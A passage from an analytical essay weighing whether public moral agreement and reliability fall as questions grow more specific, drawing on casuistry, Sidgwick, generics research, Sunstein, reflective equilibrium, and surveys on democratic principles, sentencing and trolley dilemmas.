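The commission's record is therefore important evidence that people judge cases well, but the commissioners were very unlike a majority of the public, since they were a few selected people who studied the questions for years. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) dates their work to 1975–1978 and says that officials chose them partly for political reasons. Braunack-Mayer adds that the commissioners considered problems most people rarely face, and that we know what happened only from Jonsen and Toulmin's own observations.

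Braunack-Mayer looked for casuistry in more ordinary settings by interviewing 15 general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems in their work. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 stories, 49 of which the doctors used to illustrate a rule of thumb. One doctor believed in being honest with patients but would never tell anyone how long they had to live. He supported this limit with the story of a woman who was still alive two and a half years after a hospital gave her a few months to live.

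So the doctors reasoned from cases but mostly lacked clear paradigms. Their cases came from private experience and had not gone through the public debate that casuists rely on to correct mistakes. The doctors were also volunteers, and the interviews are evidence of how they reasoned, not of whether they were right.

It is also unclear whether the National Commission was judging particular cases. A recommendation about consent for research on five-year-olds covers thousands of children and many experiments. Brock (1995) points out in *Public Moral Discourse* that ethics commissions usually evaluate policies, and that a verdict on a single act may not carry over to a policy. Someone can think euthanasia would be right for one dying patient and still oppose a law permitting it, because she expects doctors to abuse the law. The commissioners' "particular judgments" were therefore moderately general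 rules, more specific than "respect persons" but much less specific than a verdict on the angry owner.

The principles that divided the commissioners were also unusual, because Catholicism and humanism are whole moral outlooks. A Catholic and a humanist can both accept a more specific principle such as "lying is wrong", and the commissioners did agree on principles at roughly that level. Congress had required them to identify the basic ethical principles of research, and according to Beauchamp they struggled to do so from 1974 to 1978. Their Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence (which includes not harming research subjects) and justice.

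In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a 1998 talk, Jonsen says that the commissioners believed in principles but worked as casuists. He notes that they did not try to say how the three principles should be balanced against each other, and Toulmin told HHS that they had not thought enough about this. So the commissioners agreed on some general principles as well as on many detailed recommendations, but disagreed about the outlooks behind the principles. This is much weaker support for case judgments than Toulmin's story suggests on its own.

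### Consensus and compromise

A committee can also agree on a recommendation that few of its members think is right. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons, from compromise, in which they make concessions but keep their own views. He counts the National Commission's agreement as overlapping consensus.

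His main example of compromise is the Warnock Committee, a British inquiry that considered research on human embryos. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, while others gave it a much lower status and stressed the medical benefits. The majority recommended allowing research only up to 14 days after fertilization. A member could support the limit without believing it marked a moral boundary, so the agreement is poor evidence that the members judged correctly.

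Committees that can only advise have a particular incentive to agree. Morris Abram, who chaired a later body called the President's Commission, and Susan Wolf argued that such a commission has only the power of persuasion and needs near unanimity to have any effect. Benjamin reports two criticisms of that commission's work on access to health care. Ronald Bayer objected that it had replaced a right to health care with a weaker societal obligation to provide access in order to reach agreement. Baruch Brody complained that it had avoided the underlying disagreement about distributive justice, and so had no coherent approach.

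Neither critic was writing about the National Commission, but its recommendations were also advisory, so its members may have felt similar pressure. If so, some of the agreement that impressed Toulmin could have been strategic. His claim that the commissioners were *sure* of their recommendations would count against this, but it is his impression of what they thought.

Other committees have failed to agree about specific questions. Benjamin describes Ruth Macklin's account of a hospital committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood on religious grounds. Some members thought that a pregnant Witness had the same right to refuse a lifesaving transfusion as any other adult. Some physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept her refusal. After two years and several reversals, the committee gave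 up on guidelines for pregnant Witnesses and decided to describe the competing principles and leave the decision to the patient and her clinician.

The hospital committee could agree on which principles were in conflict but not on what to do, which is the reverse of what Toulmin saw. Something similar happened in 1991 on a committee that included Benjamin and advised the US organ transplant network. It agreed that the principles of medical benefit, justice and patient autonomy should govern most decisions about who gets an organ. It rejected resolving conflicts between them case by case, because people's intuitions about such cases differ so widely. A subcommittee then split three to two on whether alcoholic patients who had stopped drinking should compete equally for livers, and the final document took no position.

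### How casuists can reply

These failures need not trouble a casuist. The pregnant Witness's case lies between two much clearer ones, that of an adult who refuses blood when only her own life is at stake and that of a parent who refuses it for a young child. Casuistry predicts disagreement when a case resembles two paradigms that support opposite verdicts. It also predicts that the hospital committee would find cases involving other adult Witnesses easier, and the members did get stuck only on the pregnant ones.

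The reply is plausible, but casuists could use it to explain away any disagreement if they counted a case as far from a paradigm just because people disagree about it. They need a measure of distance that doesn't depend on disagreement. For example, researchers could ask one group how closely each case resembles some agreed paradigms, and ask another group for verdicts. If casuists are right, the second group should agree less about the cases that the first group rated as less similar, even when all the descriptions are equally detailed.

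Agreement would still not establish accuracy. In a 1990 review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Gaffney objects that Jonsen and Toulmin seem certain the commission's consensus was correct but give no reason to think so. Toulmin does suggest one when he attributes moral perceptions to the "natural reason" of all reflective people. This would explain why a Catholic and a humanist reach the same verdict, but a shared upbringing or profession could also explain it, and could lead both to the same mistake.

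Another worry is that judging case by case makes it easier to favor oneself. Jonsen himself warns that unscrupulous people look for exceptions that benefit them, and Toulmin concedes that Pascal probably had a point about the Jesuits' rich penitents. Toulmin answers that we should change how people use their discretion instead of replacing it with rigid rules. He describes a disabled woman whose welfare payments did not cover her rent and food. When she began to earn a little by running a telephone answering service from her bed, the local office cut her payments and ordered her to return some of the money. An official with discretion could have seen that the rule was producing an absurd result. The example is a good reason to allow exceptions, but it is an easy case, and the official would have gained nothing by bending the rule.

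Toulmin's own history of Roman law suggests when people can judge cases well without rules. In early Rome, priests settled disputes without having to cite a rule or give reasons. Toulmin thinks this worked because the city was small, its people shared a tradition of fairness and they trusted the judges. Rules became more important as the number of disputes grew, less trusted judges took over some of the work and Rome came to govern foreign peoples with other customs. A majority of the public in a large modern country is much more like the later Romans, so it mostly lacks the conditions that made the priests' judgments work.

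## The case that neither level is more reliable as such

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, found fault with moral judgments at both levels. He noticed that the same act can look right to someone at one time and wrong at another, even though she has learned nothing important about it. People who seem equally competent also disagree about the same act. In a later chapter, Sidgwick added that complicated circumstances make a case harder to judge, and that self-interest and sympathy distort people's judgment. These problems lead people to turn to general rules.

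This would support the gradient claim if the general rules did better. But Sidgwick thought the rules people agree on are too imprecise to answer the questions that made people look for a rule. For example, nearly everyone accepts that we ought to tell the truth, but this doesn't settle whether a lawyer may say something false for a client.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick wanted to know whether any maxim of ordinary morality is self-evident, meaning that someone who understands it can see that it is true without inferring it from anything else. Because people easily mistake a strong feeling or a familiar phrase for this kind of insight, Sidgwick sets four conditions for trusting a proposition that seems self-evident:

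1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which should expose beliefs that come only from desire, habit or authority.
3. It is consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody who is equally likely to be right denies it.

He thinks the maxims of ordinary morality get nearly universal assent only while they are vague. When someone makes them precise enough to meet the first condition, people stop agreeing about them.

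Sidgwick considers promise-keeping the strongest candidate, because it seems simpler and more certain than other moral rules. The maxim "promises ought to be kept" needs several qualifications, and he thinks everyone would accept three of them once they understood them. A promise binds only in the sense in which both parties understood it, the person who received it can cancel it, and it cannot override an earlier obligation. He compares these qualifications to the definition of a circle, which most people couldn't produce but would recognize as what they meant by "round".

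Sidgwick says that conscientious people disagree about other qualifications. Suppose a man promises to lend his brother money for a shop. Is he still bound if the brother misled him about the shop's debts or pressured him into promising? What if the loan would now ruin him and help his brother only a little, or would harm the brother, who doesn't realize it would? Sidgwick thinks a "decided majority" might support some of these qualifications, but he sees no clear consensus on any. He concludes that people confidently assert the unqualified maxim only because they haven't thought of these questions.

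The two versions of the maxim therefore fail different conditions:

| Condition | "Promises ought to be kept" | The maxim with all its exceptions written in |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and precise | Fails | Passes |
| Self-evident on reflection | Seems to pass until one thinks of the exceptions | Fails, because it is too complicated to seem self-evident |
| Consistent with other maxims | Fails, because it collides with other duties | Passes, if the exceptions cover the collisions |
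| Undisputed | Passes | Fails |

The second version is much more precise than the first, but it is still a general principle. "A promise is not binding if a false statement induced it" applies to every promise obtained that way. Sidgwick says people disagree about such questions both in general and in particular cases. If he is right, agreement falls as soon as someone makes the maxim precise, before anyone describes a particular promise. A researcher who compared "promises ought to be kept" with a verdict on the brother's loan would find less agreement about the loan and might attribute the difference to the details of the case, although people already disagreed about the general question.

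Sidgwick had no survey data. He relied on his own sense of what people think and asked his readers to check it against theirs.

Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that Sidgwick treats the maxims as absolute. W. D. Ross later proposed that our duties hold other things equal, so stronger duties can outweigh them. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across accident victims, you have a duty to keep the promise and a stronger duty to help. These duties compete but don't contradict each other, so the maxim can meet the third condition without exceptions.

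Ross's idea also handles the loan that would ruin the lender, who can say that his promise still counts but something else counts for more. It helps less when the brother has lied about his debts, because people then disagree about whether the promise binds at all. Hurka admits that this second problem, about where a duty's boundaries lie, is serious. Sidgwick's argument therefore still applies, but to fewer of the exceptions than he thought.

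### The principles Sidgwick kept

Sidgwick did not conclude that all general principles are unreliable. Sidgwick says that "I ought to keep my promises" is not self-evident to him, however true it may be, but he accepts a few more abstract principles as self-evident:

- Justice: if an act is right for me and wrong for you, some difference between our natures or circumstances must explain why.
- Prudence: I should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later.
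- Benevolence: I should not prefer my own smaller good to someone else's greater good.

He concedes that these principles are too abstract to determine directly what anyone should do in a particular case. If the lender thinks he may break his promise because circumstances have changed, the principle of justice requires him to allow his brother the same excuse in the same situation, but it doesn't settle whether the excuse is good.

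Sidgwick's view therefore supports reflection on precise principles but gives little support to majority opinion about general ones. He thinks a philosopher's job is to tell people what they ought to think rather than what they do think. According to Skelton's *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (2010), Sidgwick holds that agreement has no positive value as evidence, although disagreement can reduce our confidence. Sidgwick remarks that most people have practically nothing except general consent to rely on, but he denies that accepting a claim on this ground makes it self-evident to them.

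It isn't clear that Sidgwick's own principles pass his test. He bases utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, on a principle of benevolence. Hurka replies that people accept this principle only if it means that we should promote everyone's good, other things being equal, which is too weak to support utilitarianism. Many people reject it if it means that we must always produce the most good. One could also read it as a claim about whose good to promote, which leaves room for other duties, but people who think they may favor their own children would still object. So even very abstract principles seem to lose support as they become precise.

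### How a generic can pass for a strict rule

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, offer a psychological explanation of why people accept general principles too easily. "Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, a generalization that can be true despite exceptions. It is true even though only female ducks lay eggs, whereas "All ducks lay eggs" is a universal claim and is false. Similarly, "Lying is wrong" is a generic that can be true even if one may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, but "Lying is always wrong" is false if even one lie is permissible.

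Lerner and Leslie argue that people who consider a universal claim first consult the matching generic. If the generic is true, the universal claim seems attractive, and people reject it only if they then think of a counterexample. Someone who is in a hurry, or who finds the claim so plausible that she doesn't look for counterexamples, will accept a false universal claim because the matching generic is true.

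Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg asked adults to judge universal claims about animals and other kinds of thing. Participants accepted false claims like "all tigers have stripes" 78% of the time, and claims like "all lions have manes", which are false of most members of the kind, 51% of the time. Ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors. In another experiment, on 40% of trials, participants accepted a claim like the one about lions and then correctly said that only one sex has the feature. When they answered the question about the sexes first, they still made the mistake on 19% of trials.

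A finding by Jönsson and Hampton bears more directly on the gradient claim. People were much less willing to accept "all dirty German lambs are friendly" than "all lambs are friendly", even though the first claim follows from the second and so must be at least as probable. Someone could make the same mistake about morality by accepting "all promises must be kept" while doubting "all promises to dishonest business partners must be kept". A survey would then show less confidence in the more specific claim, but the mistake would be that the person was too confident in the general one.

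The evidence that people make this mistake with moral claims is indirect. It occurs with features that people think belong to the nature of a kind, such as a tiger's stripes, and Lerner and Leslie argue that people think of wrongness in this way. "Acts of lying, by virtue of being acts of lying, are wrong" sounds natural, whereas "cars, by virtue of being cars, have radios" does not. Lerner and Leslie relied on their own judgments of the moral sentences and acknowledge that a full investigation would test the sentences on participants. They also cite an experiment by Van Bavel and colleagues, in which people were more willing to say that everyone should have to do something, or that nobody should be allowed to, when they had evaluated it morally than when they had evaluated it practically. This suggests that people generalize moral judgments easily, but not that the resulting rules are false.

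When a universal principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, Lerner and Leslie recommend trusting the case judgment by default, so they do not themselves think the two levels are equally reliable. They allow an exception if many other case judgments support the principle and there is reason to think the conflicting one comes from something unreliable, such as selfishness. One of their examples is someone who sees nothing wrong with buying a luxury car instead of giving the money to people in extreme poverty. If that judgment comes from selfishness, it might have to give way to a well-supported principle about helping others.

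Their argument is a good reason to distrust "lying is always wrong", but not "lying is wrong". Most people who say "lying is wrong" probably mean it as a generic, which is consistent with approving of some lies. The argument also doesn't show that judgments about cases are accurate. Counterexamples correct a false rule only if people judge them correctly, and someone who wrongly approves of a lie will reject a rule that was right about it.

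### Agreements that skip a level

People can also agree at one level of generality while disagreeing at the levels above or below it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls these incompletely theorized agreements. In one kind, people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it implies, as when they favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein thinks such agreements sometimes make it possible to write a constitution, as in Eastern European countries that adopted abstract provisions and then disputed what they meant. Legislators do something similar when they require regulations to be "reasonable" and let an agency decide what that involves.

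In the other main kind of incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on an outcome and a narrow rule that supports it, but not on a deeper theory. Judges can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense and that a particular driver broke it, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) says that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to a more specific question that they can agree on. The National Commission's agreement on research rules was similar.

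Sunstein thinks people often agree on a general principle while disagreeing about specific cases, and that they also often agree on cases while disagreeing about principles. If so, agreement neither rises nor falls steadily as questions become more specific. He also describes principles that people accept while disagreeing about both the underlying theory and specific cases, so agreement is highest at the middle level of generality. For example, some people accept that government may not discriminate by race without agreeing on a theory of equality or on whether prisons may segregate inmates when racial tensions are severe.

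One practical reason to expect this variety is that people who have to write a constitution or decide a case look for a level at which they can agree, and that level depends on what they disagree about. Legislators will choose a vague phrase when they are divided over details, for example, and judges divided over theories will choose a narrow ruling.

Sunstein values these agreements partly because they let people who disagree live together and respect each other, which even a mistaken agreement can do. If Huemer is right to trust mid-level intuitions least, people could be wrong most often at the level where they agree most.

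Some general principles that people agree on also have almost no content. Sunstein's first example is that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. "Murder" usually means wrongful killing, so anyone who understands the word will agree that murder is wrong, and the disagreement about abortion is partly about whether the word applies. Sidgwick warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they amount to saying that it is right to do what is right.

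### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, a method developed by the philosopher John Rawls, does not rank the two levels in advance. A person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. She starts from considered judgments, which exclude any that she makes hesitantly, that change over time or that she stands to gain from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that considered judgments can be at any level of generality, from verdicts about particular situations to abstract conditions on moral principles.

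Suppose a woman starts with three judgments:

1. Promises must always be kept.
2. One may miss a lunch appointment to help the victims of an accident.
3. An excuse that is good enough for me is good enough for anyone in the same situation.

The first two conflict, and she is surer of the second. She therefore replaces the first with the principle that one may break a promise whenever breaking it does slightly more good. But that would allow her to keep money she owes a friend and give it to a stranger who needs it a little more. She thinks this would be wrong, so she revises the principle again to require a large benefit.

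So far, case judgments have corrected principles. Then she remembers once breaking a promise to her brother because she was tired. She thought nothing of it at the time, but she would have resented the same excuse from him. The third judgment, which is more abstract than any rule about promises, now leads her to give up a judgment about a particular case.

Every judgment is open to revision, including abstract ones. Rawls thought it possible but highly unlikely that we would find principles compelling enough to accept over all our considered judgments. Sidgwick was much more optimistic about finding self-evident principles.

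Reflective equilibrium is compatible with the view that neither level is more reliable, but doesn't show that the view is true. A thousand people could use the method and nearly always give up their case judgments. The initial screening for self-interested judgments may also remove more judgments about cases than about principles, because people stand to gain from their verdicts about their own promises more often than from their views about promises in general.

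The method also relies on people's confidence to decide what to revise. Lerner and Leslie object that confidence in a strict principle may come only from the truth of the matching generic, which would be a poor reason to keep the principle. A person whose principles and verdicts share the same bias can also reach equilibrium without discovering the bias. For example, a slaveholder who believed in natural hierarchy could make all his judgments fit together.

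### How much a vague principle rules out

Even if Sidgwick is right that general principles are vague, agreement on them can still have value, because a principle can be vague about some cases and clear about most. "Promises ought to be kept" doesn't settle whether the misled lender is bound, but it does rule out breaking a promise because one no longer feels like keeping it. Sidgwick himself says that most of the conduct each moral notion requires is "sufficiently clear", and that ordinary morality may be perfectly adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances.

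This is a serious objection to treating the levels alike. Suppose that out of 1,000 promises, 950 are clear and 50 raise one of Sidgwick's disputed questions. Two people who accept the vague principle could disagree about all 50 and still agree about 95% of promises. Their agreement on the principle would be substantive, unlike agreement on a sham-axiom, which rules out nothing. But if people mostly seek moral advice about the disputed 50, a majority could be right about the principle and often wrong about the cases people ask about.

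That would be a good practical reason to trust majorities more on general principles. But it wouldn't show that specificity causes the errors, because the 950 clear promises are just as specific as the 50 disputed ones. The objection therefore holds only for the cases people tend to ask about, not for specific cases in general.

### What the three positions predict

These positions make different predictions about what would happen if researchers varied one feature of a question at a time:

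| Change or comparison | If general judgments are more reliable | If case judgments are more reliable | If neither is more reliable as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant detail to an easy case | More errors | No more errors | No more errors |
| Make a principle precise but keep it general | Little loss of reliability | People find exceptions and reject it | Agreement falls if the vague wording hid a dispute |
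| Ask people to resolve a conflict between a principle and a verdict | Better reflection favors the principle | Better reflection favors the verdict | The result depends on the conflict |
| Compare familiar and strange cases described in equal detail | Little difference, if detail is what matters | Casuists expect more errors about strange cases | More errors about strange cases |

Casuists and people who think neither level is more reliable make similar predictions about strange cases, since both think reliability depends on more than specificity. They differ most when a principle conflicts with a verdict about a case. A casuist expects a clear case to correct a principle, while someone who favors neither level also expects well-supported principles to correct verdicts fairly often.

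The simplest test of the gradient claim is to add irrelevant details to a case. Researchers could ask people whether to return a borrowed umbrella that its owner wants back, then add the umbrella's color, the day of the week and the owner's street. If people began to disagree, specificity itself would seem to be the cause.

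## Whether agreement falls as questions become more specific

If the gradient claim is true, one might expect people to agree less about specific questions than about general ones. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, for which Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed voters in two American university towns to find out whether they agreed on the basic principles of democracy. Political theorists of the time often claimed that a democracy needs such agreement but rarely checked whether it existed.

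### Democratic principles in two university towns

Prothro and Grigg drew a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both towns had an unusually large number of highly educated people, which the two researchers expected to make agreement look higher than it was elsewhere. Interviewers first asked whether each voter agreed with five abstract statements:

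- Democracy is the best form of government.
- Majority vote should decide who holds public office.
- Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy.
- The minority should be free to criticize what the majority decides.
- People in the minority should be free to try to win over the majority.

Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each statement, and agreement was high among all the main social groups. The interviewers also read out ten specific statements. Prothro and Grigg had worked out in advance which answer to each one followed from the abstract principles:

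| Specific statement | Answer that follows from the principles | Majority in Ann Arbor | Majority in Tallahassee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Disagreed | Agreed |
| Only taxpayers should vote on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Agreed | Agreed |
| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | Disagree | Disagreed | Disagreed |
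| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Disagree | Agreed | Agreed |
| A doctors' association has a right to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Disagreed | Disagreed |
| Someone may give a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Agreed | Agreed |
| Someone may give a speech for government ownership of big industries | Agree | Agreed | Agreed |
| An admitted Communist may give a speech for Communism | Agree | Agreed | Disagreed |
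| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Disagreed | Disagreed |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Agreed | Agreed |

Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten in either town. On six of them, opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity.

Majorities also gave answers that conflicted with principles nearly everyone had accepted. Prothro and Grigg set out the argument for the taxpayer question: every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should be able to vote on tax-supported projects. Yet 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee rejected that conclusion. If 95% of the Ann Arbor group accepted the principle, at most 5% rejected it, so at least about 71% must have accepted the principle and rejected what follows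 from it.

On every specific statement, highly educated voters gave the answer that followed from the principles more often than any other group. Prothro and Grigg concluded that these voters were more familiar with what the principles imply. Even among these voters, however, agreement reached 90% on only three statements in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee.

### Doubts about the contradictions

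The answers about specific cases contradict the general principles only if the principles imply the opposite answers. The argument for this is weak in the case about doctors. Someone could reason that doctors who vote as a bloc gain more influence than other citizens, so the principle of equal influence counts against it. Voters who wanted to keep an elected Communist out of office may have expected him to end free elections, in which case they could have appealed to the first principle on the list, that democracy is the best form of government. *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (Femia, 1979) criticizes the questionnaire more broadly as careless and reliant on a narrow idea of democracy.

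Even if the derivation is sound, people are inconsistent only if they meant the principle without exceptions. Prothro and Grigg acknowledge that there may be good reasons to restrict the vote, and say only that doing so is inconsistent with the unqualified principle. But a voter who thought that citizens should *generally* have an equal chance would probably also have agreed that "every citizen should have an equal chance." The statement may then work like the generics in the previous section, which can be true despite exceptions.

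The wording could also have exaggerated the difference between the abstract and specific statements, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five abstract statements, but disagreeing was the democratic answer to six of the ten specific ones. A tendency to agree would therefore raise support for the principles and lower it for many of the applications. It can't explain all the results, since most people in both towns rejected the two statements about excluding Black politicians, and most did not agree with the one about doctors.

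The three statements about speeches are a better test of specificity, because they have almost the same form and differ mainly in what the speaker wants to say. A clear majority would have let him speak in favor of government ownership of industry. Opinion was much more divided when he attacked religion, and most people in Tallahassee would have stopped him if he was a Communist. The Communist's speech is described in hardly more detail than the others, so people seem to have been reacting to the speaker and his views. Prothro and Grigg likewise infer that opposition to Communist speeches came from dislike of Communism.

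People's answers to the interviewers also differed from their behavior. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for that office, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him.

### Later surveys of democratic principles

In *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), Herbert McClosky found a similar pattern in national survey data from the 1950s, which he used to compare the general public with people active in politics. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but supported specific applications much less. McClosky set the threshold for consensus at 75% agreement. The politically active reached it on the rules of democratic politics, but the general public did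 not.

Agreement on these principles depends partly on how researchers ask. *democratic values* reports a 2017 UMass Lowell poll of American adults that included two principles in Prothro and Grigg's wording. Only 75% agreed that majority vote should decide who holds public office, and 62% agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Few people rejected either principle, but 16% were uncertain about the first and 29% about the second. Among people who took a side, agreement was about 88% and 86%. The samples and dates also differ, so we can't tell how much of the fall since 1960 comes from letting people say they are unsure.

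A more recent survey, *From Principle to Practice* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth 2026), asked Florida State University students about free speech both in general and in more specific situations. It analyzed answers from 364 students, about 5% of those invited, so the results may not be representative. Of these students, 93% agreed that expressing and hearing controversial views is an important part of college. Slightly fewer, 89%, thought that students should be able to express unpopular opinions without fearing consequences from the university, and 77% thought so when the consequences would come from other students.

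They were much more divided about possible restrictions. Forty percent supported disinviting a speaker if most students opposed the visit, and 44% supported restricting views that students believed would harm particular groups. Sixty percent wanted the university to evaluate the views that an event would express before approving it. Goldberg and colleagues combined the answers into two seven-point scales, for support in principle and support in practice. They estimated that students with the highest possible score for support in principle would average only 4.86 for support in practice, where 4 is neutral.

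In this survey, too, supporters of free speech had to agree with the principles but disagree with all five restrictions. And some of the practical questions weren't very specific. One was whether freedom of expression should sometimes give way when it conflicts with social harmony and inclusivity. This doesn't specify a speaker, place or opinion, so it is about as general as the principles, yet only 44% rejected it, while 37% accepted it. It differs from the popular principles in that it mentions a conflict.

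The same students agreed almost unanimously about some quite specific acts. Goldberg and colleagues asked them which responses to an offensive campus speaker were acceptable, and their answers can be compared with those about restrictions:

| Act or restriction | Most common answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the speaker challenging questions | Acceptable | 95% |
| Physically removing the speaker from the stage | Not acceptable | 95% |
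| Blocking the entrances | Not acceptable | 88% |
| Protesting outside | Acceptable | 67% |
| Having faculty stop students from expressing offensive views in class | Oppose | 59% |
| Petitioning the university to cancel the event | Acceptable | 55% |
| Attending with signs that criticize the speaker | Acceptable | 48% |

Agreement about removing the speaker was slightly higher than agreement on the most popular principle, although the question of removal is much more specific. Bringing critical signs is about equally specific, but fewer than half the students gave the same answer about it. If specificity alone reduced agreement, these two questions should have had similar results.

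The questions about religious liberty support the same conclusion. Goldberg and colleagues classed student-led prayer at nonreligious events as a matter of principle, and 69% of students supported it. Their example of a concrete situation was a proposal to stop a religious group from handing out flyers that some students found offensive, and about two-thirds opposed it. But the two questions are about equally specific, and agreement on them was nearly the same.

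### A sentencing law and the people it would imprison

Research on punishment allows a closer comparison, because researchers can ask the same people about a law and about offenders to whom it would apply. In the 1990s, the US federal government and several states passed "three strikes" laws, which required very long or life sentences for people convicted of a third serious crime. Applegate, Cullen and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*, asked residents of Cincinnati, Ohio, about such a law. About 88% supported it, but when given descriptions of particular offenders who would qualify for a life sentence under the law, only about 17% chose that sentence.

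So at least 71% must have both supported the law and chosen a lighter sentence for the offender described to them. They probably had different people in mind when they answered the two questions. Someone who hears about repeat offenders may think of a man who has committed three violent robberies, but the law also applies to people with less alarming records.

People agreed almost as much about specific cases as about the law, although the majority reversed its position. About 88% gave the same answer about the law, and about 83% agreed that the offender should get less than life. The results are often taken to show that public support collapses when people consider specific cases, which is true of support for the law's sentence but not of agreement.

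Agreement about the exact sentence was presumably lower, because people who reject life imprisonment can still prefer anything from probation to several decades. This is partly because a question with two possible answers usually produces more agreement than one with ten, even when both are about the same offender. A fair comparison of general and specific questions would therefore offer the same number of options for both.

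### Strong agreement about the ranking of crimes

The main evidence against the idea that people disagree about specific cases also comes from research on punishment. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban wrote 24 short descriptions of crimes involving violence, theft or fraud, and asked 64 people to rank them by how much punishment each offender deserved. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everybody gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was 0.95 in this study and 0.88 in a second study, which 246 people completed online.

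These are very high figures for any kind of judgment, and the descriptions were far more specific than "stealing is wrong". But *W* is a forgiving statistic when the items differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose everyone sorted the 24 crimes into the same four grades, with six crimes in each, and then ordered the crimes within each grade at random. There are 276 ways to pair two of the crimes, and people would be evenly split about 60 of those pairs. Yet *W* would still be about 0.94:

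- The ranks from 1 to 24 have a variance of (24² − 1)/12, or about 47.9.
- With many people, the average rank of every crime would be close to the middle of its grade, which is 3.5, 9.5, 15.5 or 21.5.
- These averages have a variance of 45.
- *W* is the variance of the average ranks divided by the largest variance they could have, so it is 45/47.9, or about 0.94.

A value of 0.95 is compatible with a good deal of disagreement about crimes of similar seriousness, as long as people agree that murder is worse than shoplifting. People were not necessarily guessing within grades.

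People can also agree on which crimes deserve more punishment than others but disagree about how much each deserves. Someone who would imprison a burglar for a month and a robber for a year ranks the two crimes the same way as someone who would choose five years and twenty. Robinson and Kurzban's results are therefore compatible with wide disagreement about how severe a particular sentence should be, which a judge has to decide when sentencing a burglar.

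People agreed much less when Robinson and Kurzban asked about crimes outside this core, such as drug offenses and prostitution. These descriptions were also specific, so specificity cannot explain why they produced more disagreement. People can agree that theft and assault are serious wrongs and still disagree about whether selling sex or drugs wrongs anyone. They would then disagree about a particular offender because they already disagreed about that kind of act.

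### Sacrificial dilemmas in 42 countries

Cross-cultural research shows the same difference between agreeing on how to rank cases and agreeing on a verdict. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, asked volunteers on a website about three dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first, a man can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the side track loops back, so the trolley will stop only because it hits the person there. In the third, the man would have to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

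Overall, 81% approved of the sacrifice in the first dilemma, 72% in the second and 51% in the third. Approval followed this order in all 42 countries. But the level of approval varied considerably between countries, and people were more likely to reject the sacrifices in countries where it is harder to leave old relationships and form new ones.

The three stories have about the same amount of detail, but agreement ranged from 81% on the first to almost an even split on the third. A researcher who used only one of them could therefore conclude that people agree fairly well about specific cases or that they don't, depending on the story. All three are also sacrificial dilemmas, which are difficult by design, so they are a poor guide to how often people disagree about specific cases in general.

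### How researchers choose the questions

The choice of cases is the most serious weakness in this evidence. Researchers learn little by asking whether a man may punch a stranger for fun, so they tend to choose cases on which they expect people to differ. Prothro and Grigg asked about Communists, one of the most unpopular groups in the United States in the 1950s, and Goldberg and colleagues deliberately asked about contested situations. These choices made sense for their purposes, but we can't infer from these results how much people agree about a typical case.

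The effect can be large. Suppose, as with the promises in the previous section, that 950 of every 1,000 everyday cases are easy, and that 98% of people give the same answer to each of them. The other 50 are difficult, with 60% agreement. Average agreement is then 96.1%:

(950 × 98% + 50 × 60%) / 1,000 = 96.1%

If 95% of people accept the relevant general principle, agreement is slightly higher across all the cases than on the principle. But a researcher who samples only from the 50 difficult cases will report that agreement falls from 95% to 60%. Asking more people won't correct this mistake, because it comes from how the cases were chosen.

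The choice of principles can also affect the comparison. "Lying is wrong" and "everyone should have free speech" are natural examples because people widely accept them. Researchers could instead ask whether abortion is wrong, or whether the state should ever execute criminals. People disagree about these general questions, but nearly everyone would agree that a particular man should return a particular umbrella. Comparing these questions would make agreement seem to rise as questions become more specific.

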